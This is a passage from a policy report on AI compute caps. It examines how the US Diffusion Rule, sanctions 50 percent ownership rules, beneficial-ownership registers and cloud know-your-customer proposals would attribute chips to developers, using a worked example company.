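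The purchase could also produce a double count. If the acquired company kept its own universal approval, both companies would have the same total of 1,200,000 H100e, because one is the parent of the other. Each could claim the right to install a quarter of that total outside the allied group, for a combined 600,000 H100e, or half of everything the family owns. The agency would surely have resisted this reading, but the paragraph does not clearly exclude it.

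A company under a percentage limit wants its chips at home to count, but a company under a fixed cap wants as few as possible to count anywhere. The purchase of 200,000 H100e would use up room under a fixed cap instead of creating it. The wording would therefore work better for acquisitions in a holdings cap than it did in the rule. It would work worse for renting and sister companies, because a developer could use either to escape the cap.

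### Chip reports and ownership checks

Approved companies had to report their chips to the Bureau of Industry and Security every February 1 and August 1. The report covered the company and all its parents and subsidiaries, and listed the quantity and type of chips bought, transferred and installed at each facility. It also included chips in transit or storage, and chips no longer held because of damage, failure or resale. A universally approved company had to give 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving them between countries.

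A holdings cap would need reports much like these. They would have come from the companies themselves and covered idle chips as well as running ones, whereas Epoch AI has to infer most of its figures from sales and power consumption. One weakness is that a clause on installed chips is awkwardly worded and can be read as leaving out the middle group of countries, where the 25% and 7% limits applied, although a separate breakdown of total computing power does include them.

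The other weakness is that the agency would measure the 50% limit for US companies "on the reporting dates", so a company could exceed it in March and comply by August. Moving tens of thousands of chips back to the United States before a reporting date would be slow and expensive, but the company could instead sell its foreign chips to a financing vehicle and lease them back, which would require only a contract.

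The rule had much more detailed criteria for who could own an approved company than for whose chips counted toward the total. Paragraph 13 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's supplement required the company, its parents and its subsidiaries to be free of ownership, control or influence connected with China or the other embargoed countries. Most of the criteria came from the rules for US contractors that handle classified information. The criteria covered anything showing that a foreign interest could influence the company's operations or management, with no minimum shareholding.

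A company also had to disclose any of its shares, rights to receive shares later, or debt held by investors from those countries or by parties on US restricted lists. Stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, were exempt, but only in companies traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or an allied country. For any company worth more than $100 million, the $1 million limit was the lower one. Holders who acted together, even informally, counted as one. If two affiliated Chinese funds each held $600,000 of shares, the company would have to report both because their combined stake was $1.2 million.

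These provisions address problems that a holdings cap would also face, such as investors who split a stake among several names or hold only a right to shares. But the rule used them only to decide whether to approve a company. A company had to disclose an embargoed investor with $2 million in shares, while an American investor could hold 30% and supply most of the company's computing power without adding any chips to the company's total. This may be because officials can weigh influence case by case when they approve a company, whereas a total that the company recalculates twice a year needs a simpler test.

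### The example company under the ownership wording

If the example company is American and has universal approval, its total under the ownership wording is 150,000 H100e, or 30% of a 500,000 cap. Counting the chips to which the company and its majority-owned companies hold title gives the same total. The investor's chips are excluded because a 15% stake does not make the investor a parent.

The percentage limits would apply to those 150,000 H100e. The company could place up to 75,000 of its own H100e outside the United States, including up to 37,500 outside the allied group, with no more than 10,500 in any one country outside that group. Suppose the leased data center, which holds 200,000 H100e, is in the United Arab Emirates. None of those chips would count toward the company's limits, because they belong to the financing vehicle.

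The vehicle would need its own approval. Universal approval would not help, because all its chips would be in a single middle-group country, but the vehicle could seek national approval. The national allocation would have covered 200,000 H100e from the third quarter of 2026. If the example company ran the site, it would need national approval as the operator, but the rule does not specify whether the chips would then count against the operator's allocation as well as the owner's.

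A change in shareholdings could have a much larger effect. If the investor raised its stake from 15% to a majority, it would become a parent, and every advanced chip it owned would count toward the example company's total. With an investor the size of Google, that total would rise from 30% of a 500,000 cap to roughly ten times the cap, even though the company had not gained the use of any more chips.

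### Arguments for the rule and objections to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that training the most advanced models requires large clusters of advanced chips, so a government that controls where the chips go can influence where such models appear. The bureau feared that hostile states or terrorists could use these models to develop weapons, attack computer networks or conduct mass surveillance. It saw some risk of theft or diversion even in allied countries, and more in all other foreign countries.

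The US government also had reasons to allow chip exports. Foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss, and US developers might need large clusters abroad. The allocations were a compromise meant to let countries in the middle group develop all but the most advanced models. In return for strict security, a company with national approval could receive more than six times the default country allocation by 2027. Through the license requirement, the government would also learn where chips went and who received them.

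This case is stronger for the company allocations, which the agency tied to an analysis of the clusters needed for training, than for the 25%, 7% and 50% limits, for which it gave no comparable derivation. Percentages also fit the argument poorly, because a dangerous cluster in a given country is no safer if its owner has many more chips in the United States. With about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google could have placed some 350,000 in one middle-group country under the 7% limit, while a nationally approved company could have had 100,000. One answer is that the agency trusted companies based in allied countries more, and that the percentages were mainly meant to keep most of the industry's capacity in those countries.

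Industry and US allies protested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes these protests as the background to the government's retreat but does not give the protesters' arguments. Allies were probably unhappy that the list of countries included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members, which left Poland, Portugal and Greece, all NATO allies, with the same default allocation as countries with no US alliance. For companies, the rule meant a worldwide license requirement, separate approvals for a site's owner and operator, and US government security standards in foreign data centers.

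The rule's main obligations were due to begin on May 15, 2025, but that month the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In practice, companies never had to submit the first chip accounts, due in August, and the agency never had to decide what "parent" meant or whether a sister company counted. There is no evidence of how companies would have rearranged their ownership in response to the rule.

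The text nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that it had "never been enforced". It removed the allocations and the approval system's percentage limits but kept the exception for chip manufacturers, in which the drafters had named sister companies.

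## Fifty percent rules and beneficial-ownership registers

The Diffusion Rule counted the chips of a company's parents and subsidiaries without defining either word. Other laws include rules for when one company counts as part of another, mostly because people under sanctions and money launderers hide behind companies. Some of these laws set a fixed percentage of ownership, some use a test of who controls the company, and some do both. A holdings cap could use either kind of test.

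### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The strictest US sanctions "block" a person, which freezes the person's property in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with them. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of blocked persons, who may be individuals or companies. If the sanctions applied only to names on the list, a blocked person could keep doing business through a new company. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) therefore treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on the list.

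OFAC adds together the stakes of different blocked persons when it applies the 50% threshold. It did not do this before August 2014, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* (2014). Until then, two blocked persons could each own 30% of a company without it being blocked. Under the 2014 guidance, the company is blocked because their combined stake is 60%.

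OFAC has published worked examples of indirect ownership. In one, blocked person X owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. Because X owns half of A, OFAC treats A as blocked and counts all of A's 50% stake in B as X's. B is therefore blocked too, even though X has only a 25% economic interest in it.

In another of the Treasury's examples, X owns 50% of company A but only 25% of company B, and A and B each own 25% of company C. A's stake in C counts as X's, but B's does not, because X owns less than half of B. X's total in C is therefore 25%, and C is not blocked.

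Under this method, whether a company is blocked can have little to do with X's economic interest in it. If X held a company through a chain of five 50% stakes, X would get about 3% of its profits, but the company would still be blocked. If X owned 49% of a holding company that owned ten others outright, X would get 49% of the profits of all ten, but none would be blocked.

Under a holdings cap, the all-or-nothing approach has the advantage of never requiring regulators to divide a chip into fractions. Adding up different people's stakes is harder to apply to a cap. It makes sense in sanctions because Americans may not deal with anyone on the list, so it doesn't matter which blocked person owns which part. But under a cap, regulators need to know whose total should include the chips. If two rival developers each own 30% of a data center company, adding their stakes shows only that developers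 own most of it.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security has a similar list for exports, the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that exporters generally cannot supply without a license. Until September 2025 a listing covered a company's branches but not its subsidiaries, because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could therefore set up new firms abroad to buy items they could not buy themselves, and that officials had to find and list those firms one at a time.

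The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The bureau copied the Treasury's method, including adding together the stakes of different listed owners. In the bureau's example, one listed company owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%, for a total of 50%, so C faces the same license requirements as the more tightly restricted of the two owners. If C owns half of company D, those requirements also apply to D.

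The bureau chose a 50% threshold partly because exporters already checked for 50% ownership under the sanctions rules, and a lower threshold would have required a second set of checks. It asked the public whether the threshold should be lower and kept the power to list companies below 50% individually. A company above the threshold could ask for an exemption.

The rule also covered customers whose ownership an exporter could not determine. In US export controls, a "red flag" is a warning sign that an exporter must look into before shipping. Under the new Red Flag 29, an exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a customer, but could not find out how much, had to get a license, as the law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. The Federal Register text also allows the exporter to resolve the doubt or use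 an existing exception. A large minority stake or shared directors called for closer checks but did not alone trigger the license requirement. Exporters were strictly liable, even for honest mistakes about ownership.

Red Flag 29 would be worth copying in a cap. Under most ownership rules, a company gains from keeping its structure obscure, but under Red Flag 29 a customer with an unclear structure could lose the sale. If a developer is known to hold shares in a data center company, a cap could likewise count that company's chips toward the developer's total until the developer shows that its stake is below the threshold.

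In *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the bureau estimated that pausing the rule for a year would save only 245 license applications. Most of the burden was in checking customers who turned out not to need a license, because the government's screening list no longer named every restricted company.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks, which left little time to see how it worked. During that period, a temporary license exempted many dealings in allied countries. Egan, Fisch and colleagues report in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the United States suspended the rule as part of a trade deal with China, which in return suspended new export controls on rare earths. The suspension began on November 10, 2025, and covered all affiliates, including those of listed companies outside China.

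The Affiliates Rule was due to return in November 2026. That September, the United States and China extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the rule's suspension to the same date. China also extended several of its own suspensions, as Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state-run Global Times. Unless the bureau acts again, the rule takes effect again when the extension ends. The bureau has not yet responded to the comments on whether 50% is too high.

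### Beneficial-ownership registers

A 50% rule depends on accurate information about who owns each company. A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the share register. Many governments now require companies to report their beneficial owners.

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 asks each country to ensure that its authorities can quickly obtain accurate, current information on beneficial owners, through a register or something equally efficient. Countries may define an owner by a minimum percentage of shares, which may not exceed 25%. If shareholdings do not show who controls a company, those collecting the information are supposed to look for someone who controls it by other means and, if they find no one,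 to record a senior manager.

The United States adopted a similar definition in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. A beneficial owner under the Act is any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Under the Treasury's reporting rule, the people with substantial control included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. One company could therefore have several beneficial owners, some of whom owned no shares.

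Even in its original form, the US register would have been poorly suited to enforcing a cap on computing power. The Act exempted companies listed on a stock exchange and large operating companies, meaning those with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in US sales. The leading AI developers would not have had to report. A financing vehicle with no staff probably would have, which could have been useful. But registers of this kind are mainly meant to identify the people at the top of an ownership chain, and regulators enforcing a cap need to identify a company partway up it. An entry that names the managers of a data center company may not show which developer the company belongs to.

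The reporting rule behind the register now covers fewer than one in a thousand of the companies it originally covered. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, it covered about 32 million companies when it took effect in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business there. Those companies do not have to name their American owners.

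In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury made the exemption permanent and said it would delete what Americans had already reported (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury called the requirement red tape for millions of law-abiding business owners and said that ending it would not compromise national security.

The courts had not forced this retreat. A federal appeals court upheld the Act, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. Later that month 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to restore the reporting duty and stop the deletion. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that the Treasury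 cannot exempt 99.9% of the businesses that Congress meant to cover. The exemption remains in force while the case proceeds, and Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun.

Banks still have to ask companies who their beneficial owners are when the companies open an account, though the Treasury plans to revise that requirement too. Each bank keeps the answers in its own files, so an agency enforcing a US holdings cap today would have no central record and would have to collect the information itself.

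### The example company at 50%, 25% and 10%

A cap could count all the chips of any company in which an actor holds at least a set percentage of the shares. The table applies three such thresholds to the example company, with chips measured in thousands of H100e. It includes 10% because US limits on futures trading use that threshold.

| Holding | The company's stake | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
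| (a) owned outright | Direct title | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (b) subsidiary | 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (c) joint venture | 40% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| (d) leased data center | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) two clouds | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (f) investor's cluster | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 150 | 250 | 250 |

Lowering the ownership threshold from 50% to 25% adds 100,000 H100e to the company's total, all of it in the joint venture whose chips the company cannot use. Lowering it further to 10%, or even 1%, would add nothing more, because the company has no shares in the businesses that own the other 650,000 H100e.

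The 15% stake in (f) is above the 10% line, but it is the investor's stake in the company, so the company's 250,000 H100e would count toward the investor's total. If the rule also attributed owners' chips to the companies they hold stakes in, as the Diffusion Rule did with parents, the investor's chips would count toward the company's total as well.

A low threshold also causes more double counting. Up to four actors can each hold 25% of a company, and up to ten can each hold 10%, and every one of them would have to count all of the company's chips. In the example, both partners would have to count the joint venture's 100,000 H100e under a 25% threshold.

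The Treasury's rule applies at "50 percent or more". A cap with the same wording would count the chips of an evenly split joint venture against both partners, while a cap that applied at "more than 50 percent" would count them against neither. Under the second wording, two developers could form an evenly split joint venture, which is a common arrangement, and build a data center of any size without adding to either one's total.

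### Getting under the line

The easiest way to avoid a fixed ownership threshold is to sell enough shares to fall below it. If the example company reduced its stake in the subsidiary from 60% to 49.9%, its total under the 50% rule would fall from 150,000 to 100,000 H100e. It could still use all the subsidiary's chips under a contract, and it would probably still choose the managers if the remaining shares were spread among many small investors. A developer with 49.9% of ten companies that each owned 200,000 H100e would have almost half the economic interest in two million H100e, but none of those chips would count toward its total.

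OFAC acknowledged this problem in its 2014 guidance. It advised caution with companies in which a blocked person has a large stake below 50%, or which a blocked person may control by other means, and warned that it may add them to the list later. This warning has some effect in sanctions because banks and exporters tend to avoid doubtful customers. It would have less effect under a cap because the developer would be judging its own structure and would have a strong incentive to interpret it favorably.

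Several holders can also act together. If a developer's founders, its largest investor and a friendly fund each owned 30% of a data center company, they could run it for the developer's benefit, and a 50% rule would count its chips against none of them. A 25% rule would count all the chips against each of the three holders, but none against the developer, which owns no shares. To catch this, a cap would need a rule for people acting in concert, like the one the Diffusion Rule applied to embargoed investors, and the regulator would need evidence of an agreement that the parties may never have written down.

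Without owning any shares, a developer can have a contractual right to choose a company's managers, veto the sale of its chips or buy all its shares later at a fixed price. The Corporate Transparency Act's reporting rule partly addresses this by treating an option to buy shares as already exercised. But a count of shares still doesn't include a veto or a supply contract for everything the company can produce.

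Registers can also be unreliable, because companies fill them in themselves and few governments check the entries thoroughly. The US database was confidential from the start, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so rivals and journalists could not spot false entries. The European Union had required its members to open their registers to the public, but its highest court struck down that requirement in 2022 as too great an intrusion on privacy.

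### Bright lines and tests of control

A control test is based on who makes a company's decisions, either instead of or in addition to the percentage owned. The Treasury sometimes uses one. According to the 2014 guidance, the sanctions on Cuba and Sudan then in force applied to some companies because of ownership or control. Merger law has its own tests of influence, with lower thresholds.

The most relevant example is California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI. It puts its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on "large frontier developers". These have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries.

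This wording includes sister companies, which the Diffusion Rule's paragraph on percentage limits appeared to leave out. A laboratory with no revenue cannot avoid the extra duties if it belongs to a rich parent. But the law does not define control. The example company clearly controls its 60% subsidiary. Its 40% joint venture is harder to classify, and so is the investor with 15% of the company's shares and a cluster the company depends on.

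That vagueness does little harm in SB 53, because a developer wrongly classed as large only has to publish some documents. Under a cap, the same mistake about one affiliate could force a company to give up hundreds of thousands of chips, so its lawyers would contest the wording of the definition.

Judges have disagreed about what counts as control under British sanctions law. Sanctions apply to a company if a sanctioned person owns more than half of it, or if one could reasonably expect that person to get their way in its affairs. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London remarked that under this test President Putin might control every company in Russia. The next month, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, a High Court judge read the test more narrowly, as covering only influence that someone already exercises, not influence they could exercise if they chose. In the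 meantime, traders had to decide whether they could pay their Russian suppliers.

A bright-line rule avoids most of this. Anyone who knows the shareholdings can do the arithmetic and get the same answer. A developer planning a joint venture can work out its total computing power before signing, and a regulator can impose a penalty without first proving who made the decisions. The drawback is that people also know exactly how to stay under the line.

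A control test is harder to escape than a fifty percent rule, because selling 10% of the shares has no effect if the same people still make the company's decisions. It is also slow to apply, and it can identify too many controllers. Anthropic's founders and the trust that can elect most of its board could each plausibly be said to control the company, so regulators applying a cap would have to choose one or count Anthropic's chips toward the holdings of both.

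The case for a bright line is weaker for a holdings cap than for sanctions. Thousands of exporters and banks have to apply the sanctions rule to companies whose ownership they can see only from outside, so they need a simple test. A cap of 500,000 H100e would affect perhaps a dozen companies, each of which knows its own structure. A regulator could make them disclose it and could examine each case individually.

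A cap could also combine the two tests. It could presume that a company's chips count against anyone who owns at least half its shares, unless that owner shows that somebody else controls the company. The regulator could also count the chips against a smaller shareholder that it finds in control. Developers would still know in most cases which chips counted against them, and officials could save the slow inquiries for structures that looked designed to avoid the 50% line. The Affiliates Rule came close to this approach, with its 50% line, its exemptions on request and the bureau's power to list companies individually.

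All of these rules, however, identify who owns or controls a company, not whose programs run on its chips. A control test might attribute the leased data center to the example company if the lease gave it enough power over the financing vehicle. Including the joint venture as well would bring the total to 450,000 H100e, still below the cap. The 400,000 H100e that the company rents from two cloud companies would not count, because renting a cloud company's chips does not give a customer control of that company.

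## Proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers

To enforce a cap that counts chips against whoever uses them, a regulator must know who rents each chip and how much computing power each renter has. Share registers do not contain this information, but cloud companies already have most of it because they bill their customers. Several proposals would require these companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do, and to report some of the results to a government. The proposals are meant to detect dangerous training runs and foreign misuse of US chips, but a regulator could use the same records to enforce a holdings cap.

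### A KYC scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the idea in detail. They started from a gap in US export controls, under which a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one over the internet. They advised against banning such rentals because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

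Their scheme works as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, initially about the number that went into training the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
2. Each provider converts the chip-hours it bills into operations and keeps a running total for each customer, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider checks its registration documents, directors and beneficial owners against official records. It also asks what the computing power is for and, where relevant, looks into subletting.
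4. If the customer reaches the threshold before the provider has finished these checks, the provider cuts off access.
5. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as companies on the Entity List or with unexplained funding.
6. A new unit in the Commerce Department supervises the providers and can order them to stop serving a customer.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure the US government later used. The example company rents 200,000 H100e from one of its two clouds. Running at a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would trigger the two warnings after about 7 and 12 days and reach the threshold after about 15.

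Egan and Heim expect the scheme to be cheap because few customers would come near the threshold. Most use far less computing power. The rest use far more, and they negotiate their orders with a sales team that already knows who they are. Banks' experience is less encouraging. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though they have vastly more customers to check than cloud providers do. They also largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston had to pay a $500,000 penalty.

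A running total of operations is the wrong measure for a holdings cap because it only grows. A customer renting a modest 10,000 H100e would pass 10^26 operations in under ten months. A cap would instead need the checks to begin at a certain level of rented capacity, which providers can also read from their customers' bills.

### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. It draws on privacy policies, technical research and interviews with six commercial providers.

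| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip is | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
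| Code and training data | No | Does not apply |

A provider can establish how much computing power a customer rents more easily than who the customer is, because a customer can give a false name but cannot rent 200,000 chips unnoticed. To check identity, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a customer's owners. This is practical when only a few customers need it.

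Providers can also often tell what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run typically keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. In one experiment, software using such signals identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would hold in real data centers, where hardware and software vary more and customers may try to hide what they are doing. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant a false report to a regulator.

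A cap that treats all chips alike does not require distinguishing training from inference, which is the use of a trained model to do things like answer users' questions. The distinction would become necessary if lawmakers exempted chips used to answer users' questions, and developers would then have a reason to make training look like inference.

### From a bill to a total

Suppose one of the example company's cloud providers bills it for 144 million H100-hours in a 30-day month. Dividing by the month's 720 hours gives an average of 200,000 H100s. For other chips, the provider first converts to H100e.

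The same bill gives an upper limit on the operations performed. An H100 can do at most 7.1 × 10^18 8-bit operations in an hour, so 144 million chip-hours allow about 1.03 × 10^27. The company would perform about 2 × 10^26 if it ran the chips at a fifth of their peak speed, and about 4 × 10^26 at two-fifths. Providers can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips are.

Converting hours to operations also requires an assumption about the number format. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of their peak. Over the same period and at the same percentage of peak, the chip's published 16-bit speed implies about 38,000 chips, and its 8-bit speed about 19,000. Because these estimates differ so much, a regulator would have to prescribe the conversion method. Capacity is simpler to calculate because it depends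 only on the type and number of chips.

However, a monthly total can hide a breach. The company could have rented 400,000 chips for 15 days and none for the other 15, and the bill would still come to 144 million chip-hours. Enforcing a limit on what an actor holds "at one time" therefore requires the start and end times of each rental. Providers have these too, since they bill on-demand machines by the hour or second and reserved ones by the day or month. Counts based on billing would also include chips that a customer reserved but left idle, as Epoch AI's estimates of use do.

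Heim and colleagues want providers to record both computing speed and total operations, because a customer might train part of a model with one provider, then continue with another. No single provider would see the total cross the threshold, but each could see that the customer was computing fast enough to reach it.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own rule for identifying cloud customers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would carry out two presidential orders. One, from January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers because hackers were renting US servers and abandoning them before investigators arrived. The other, President Biden's main order on AI (Executive Order 14110 of October 2023), added reports on large training runs.

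The rule would have applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run software they choose. The definition included free trials and whole machines dedicated to one customer. US resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not. Commenters had argued that including the subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order.

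Every provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. The provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. The bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. The provider would also have had to identify each customer's beneficial owners, defined as those with a stake of at least 25% or substantial control. It would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use.

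These checks would have been fairly light. The bureau estimated that checking each new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. Egan and Heim, by contrast, want thorough checks on a few very large customers, an approach that suits a cap much better.

Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have needed similar programs. A US provider would have had to collect information on them every year and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

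The AI reports were required in fewer cases. A provider had 15 days to report a transaction if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the transaction could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. The duty also covered a US company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in computing credits. If a provider kept its machines in another firm's building, the provider had to report, not the landlord.

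These reports would not have shown how much computing power a customer held. A foreign developer could have held 600,000 H100e without triggering a report if it ran only finished models. Providers would not have had to report on American developers or, normally, verify their identities. If the example company is American, its two cloud providers would have done no more than record its name and payment details.

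The bureau received 21 comments on an earlier notice in 2021. Some commenters thought that capable hackers would evade the checks. Others expected high costs or feared that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, raised a similar objection to the 2024 proposal. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but argued that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

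Evasion is a stronger objection to a rule aimed at hackers, who need only a few servers and a stolen credit card, than to a cap. A company that wants 200,000 H100e has to sign contracts worth billions of dollars, and would find it hard to stay anonymous. The fear of losing customers to foreign providers applies to both, but more strongly to a cap, because a developer close to its limit would have a strong incentive to rent from a country that did not report.

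The rule appears never to have taken effect. FR Tracker, a website that matches proposed rules with final ones, lists no final version in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. This removed the basis for the training reports and the reseller duties, but the 2021 order that underlies the identity checks stayed in place. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the checks as a working precedent, but the department had only proposed them. The rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 now governs some remote use of chips.

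### Reports on large clusters

Executive Order 14110 also included a reporting requirement that came closer to counting companies' holdings. According to Heim and colleagues, firms that owned or developed a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, had to report its location and total computing power. Unlike the KYC proposals, this requirement applied to companies that run their own chips.

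The threshold was the same as Aguirre's upper limit, about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 101,000 in 16-bit. If the example company's own 100,000 chips formed one cluster, it would have had to report them under the 8-bit threshold but not the 16-bit one. Its subsidiary's 50,000 chips would have been just under the 8-bit threshold and about half the 16-bit one. The leased data center's 200,000 chips would have exceeded both thresholds, but its owner's report would not have had to name the tenant.

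The reporting duty ended with the order. Ansari considers the duty evidence that governments can administer such reports, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports are when companies have a reason to mislead. Under a cap, every company near the limit would have a reason to mislead.

### Customer screening in the January 2026 rule on China

The United States did adopt know-your-customer (KYC) conditions for one group of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of licenses to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The bureau had previously refused such licenses by default.

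To qualify, the exporter had to describe how the Chinese buyer would screen its cloud customers and keep out prohibited users, such as military ones. The exporter also had to list any intended remote users that were located, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. If the buyer rented out the chips, the exporter had to confirm that it would not give prohibited users remote access, directly or through others, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

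This list would be useful under a cap because it includes users whose ultimate parent is in a listed country, even if the user is elsewhere. But the rule did not require the list to show how much computing power each user would get. The bureau also depended on private companies for the information, which the Chinese buyer gave to the exporter and the exporter gave to the bureau.

### Adding up across providers

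None of these measures produces a customer's total across all its providers. Each of the example company's cloud providers sees it using 200,000 H100e, or 40% of the cap. Only someone who combined the providers' records would see the full 400,000. Ansari rates billing records as usable today, but says their main limitations are that they don't show a customer's total across providers and don't cover chips that companies run on their own premises.

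Heim and colleagues are not very worried about customers who split their work among providers. They argue that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below a well-chosen threshold at each of them, and few providers are large enough. This argument does not apply to a holdings cap. The example company exceeds the cap by only 60% and needs just two clouds to keep each provider's count well below the limit. Leading developers already use several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, so a regulator could not treat splitting as a sign of evasion.

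Joining the records would require a common identifier, because one cloud provider may have a contract with the parent company and the other with a subsidiary of a different name. Egan and Heim would have providers record a tax number or equivalent, but these differ between countries. Banks and traders use an international code, the legal entity identifier, which could be used here too. The register would also have to link each code to an ultimate parent, using one of the ownership or control tests in other laws.

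The records must also refer to the same moment. Suppose one provider reports on the 1st of the month and another on the 15th, and a company moves 200,000 H100e from the first provider to the second on the 10th. The register would show 400,000. If the company moved them the other way, the register would show none. A single reporting date would fix this, but a company could reduce its rentals just before that date and increase them again the next day. Daily figures would be safer, and providers' billing systems could supply them.

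Someone also has to add up the computing power each customer rents from different providers. Providers could exchange records directly, but US antitrust law may restrict this, and several of them compete with their own customers. Google, for example, would learn how much computing power Anthropic rents from Amazon, and might guess from that when Anthropic was about to train a new model. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. The providers would then need a further step to add up the computing power those customers rent.

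A central register run by a regulator is simpler. Rivals would not see each other's figures, but the register would be a valuable target for spies. Privacy law would also complicate it, because the names and addresses of beneficial owners are personal data, although figures for corporate capacity are not. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US government. For a cap, that information would have to include at least each customer's total computing power.

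Requiring reports only on customers who use more than a minimum amount of computing power would protect most customers' privacy. The Commerce Department's low estimate was that its proposed rule would cover about 25 US providers. If each reported only customers with 10,000 H100e or more, a company could hide almost 250,000 H100e by staying just below that level at all 25. With a minimum of 1,000 H100e, it could hide less than 25,000, or 5% of the cap. This assumes that each provider adds together all of a customer's accounts.

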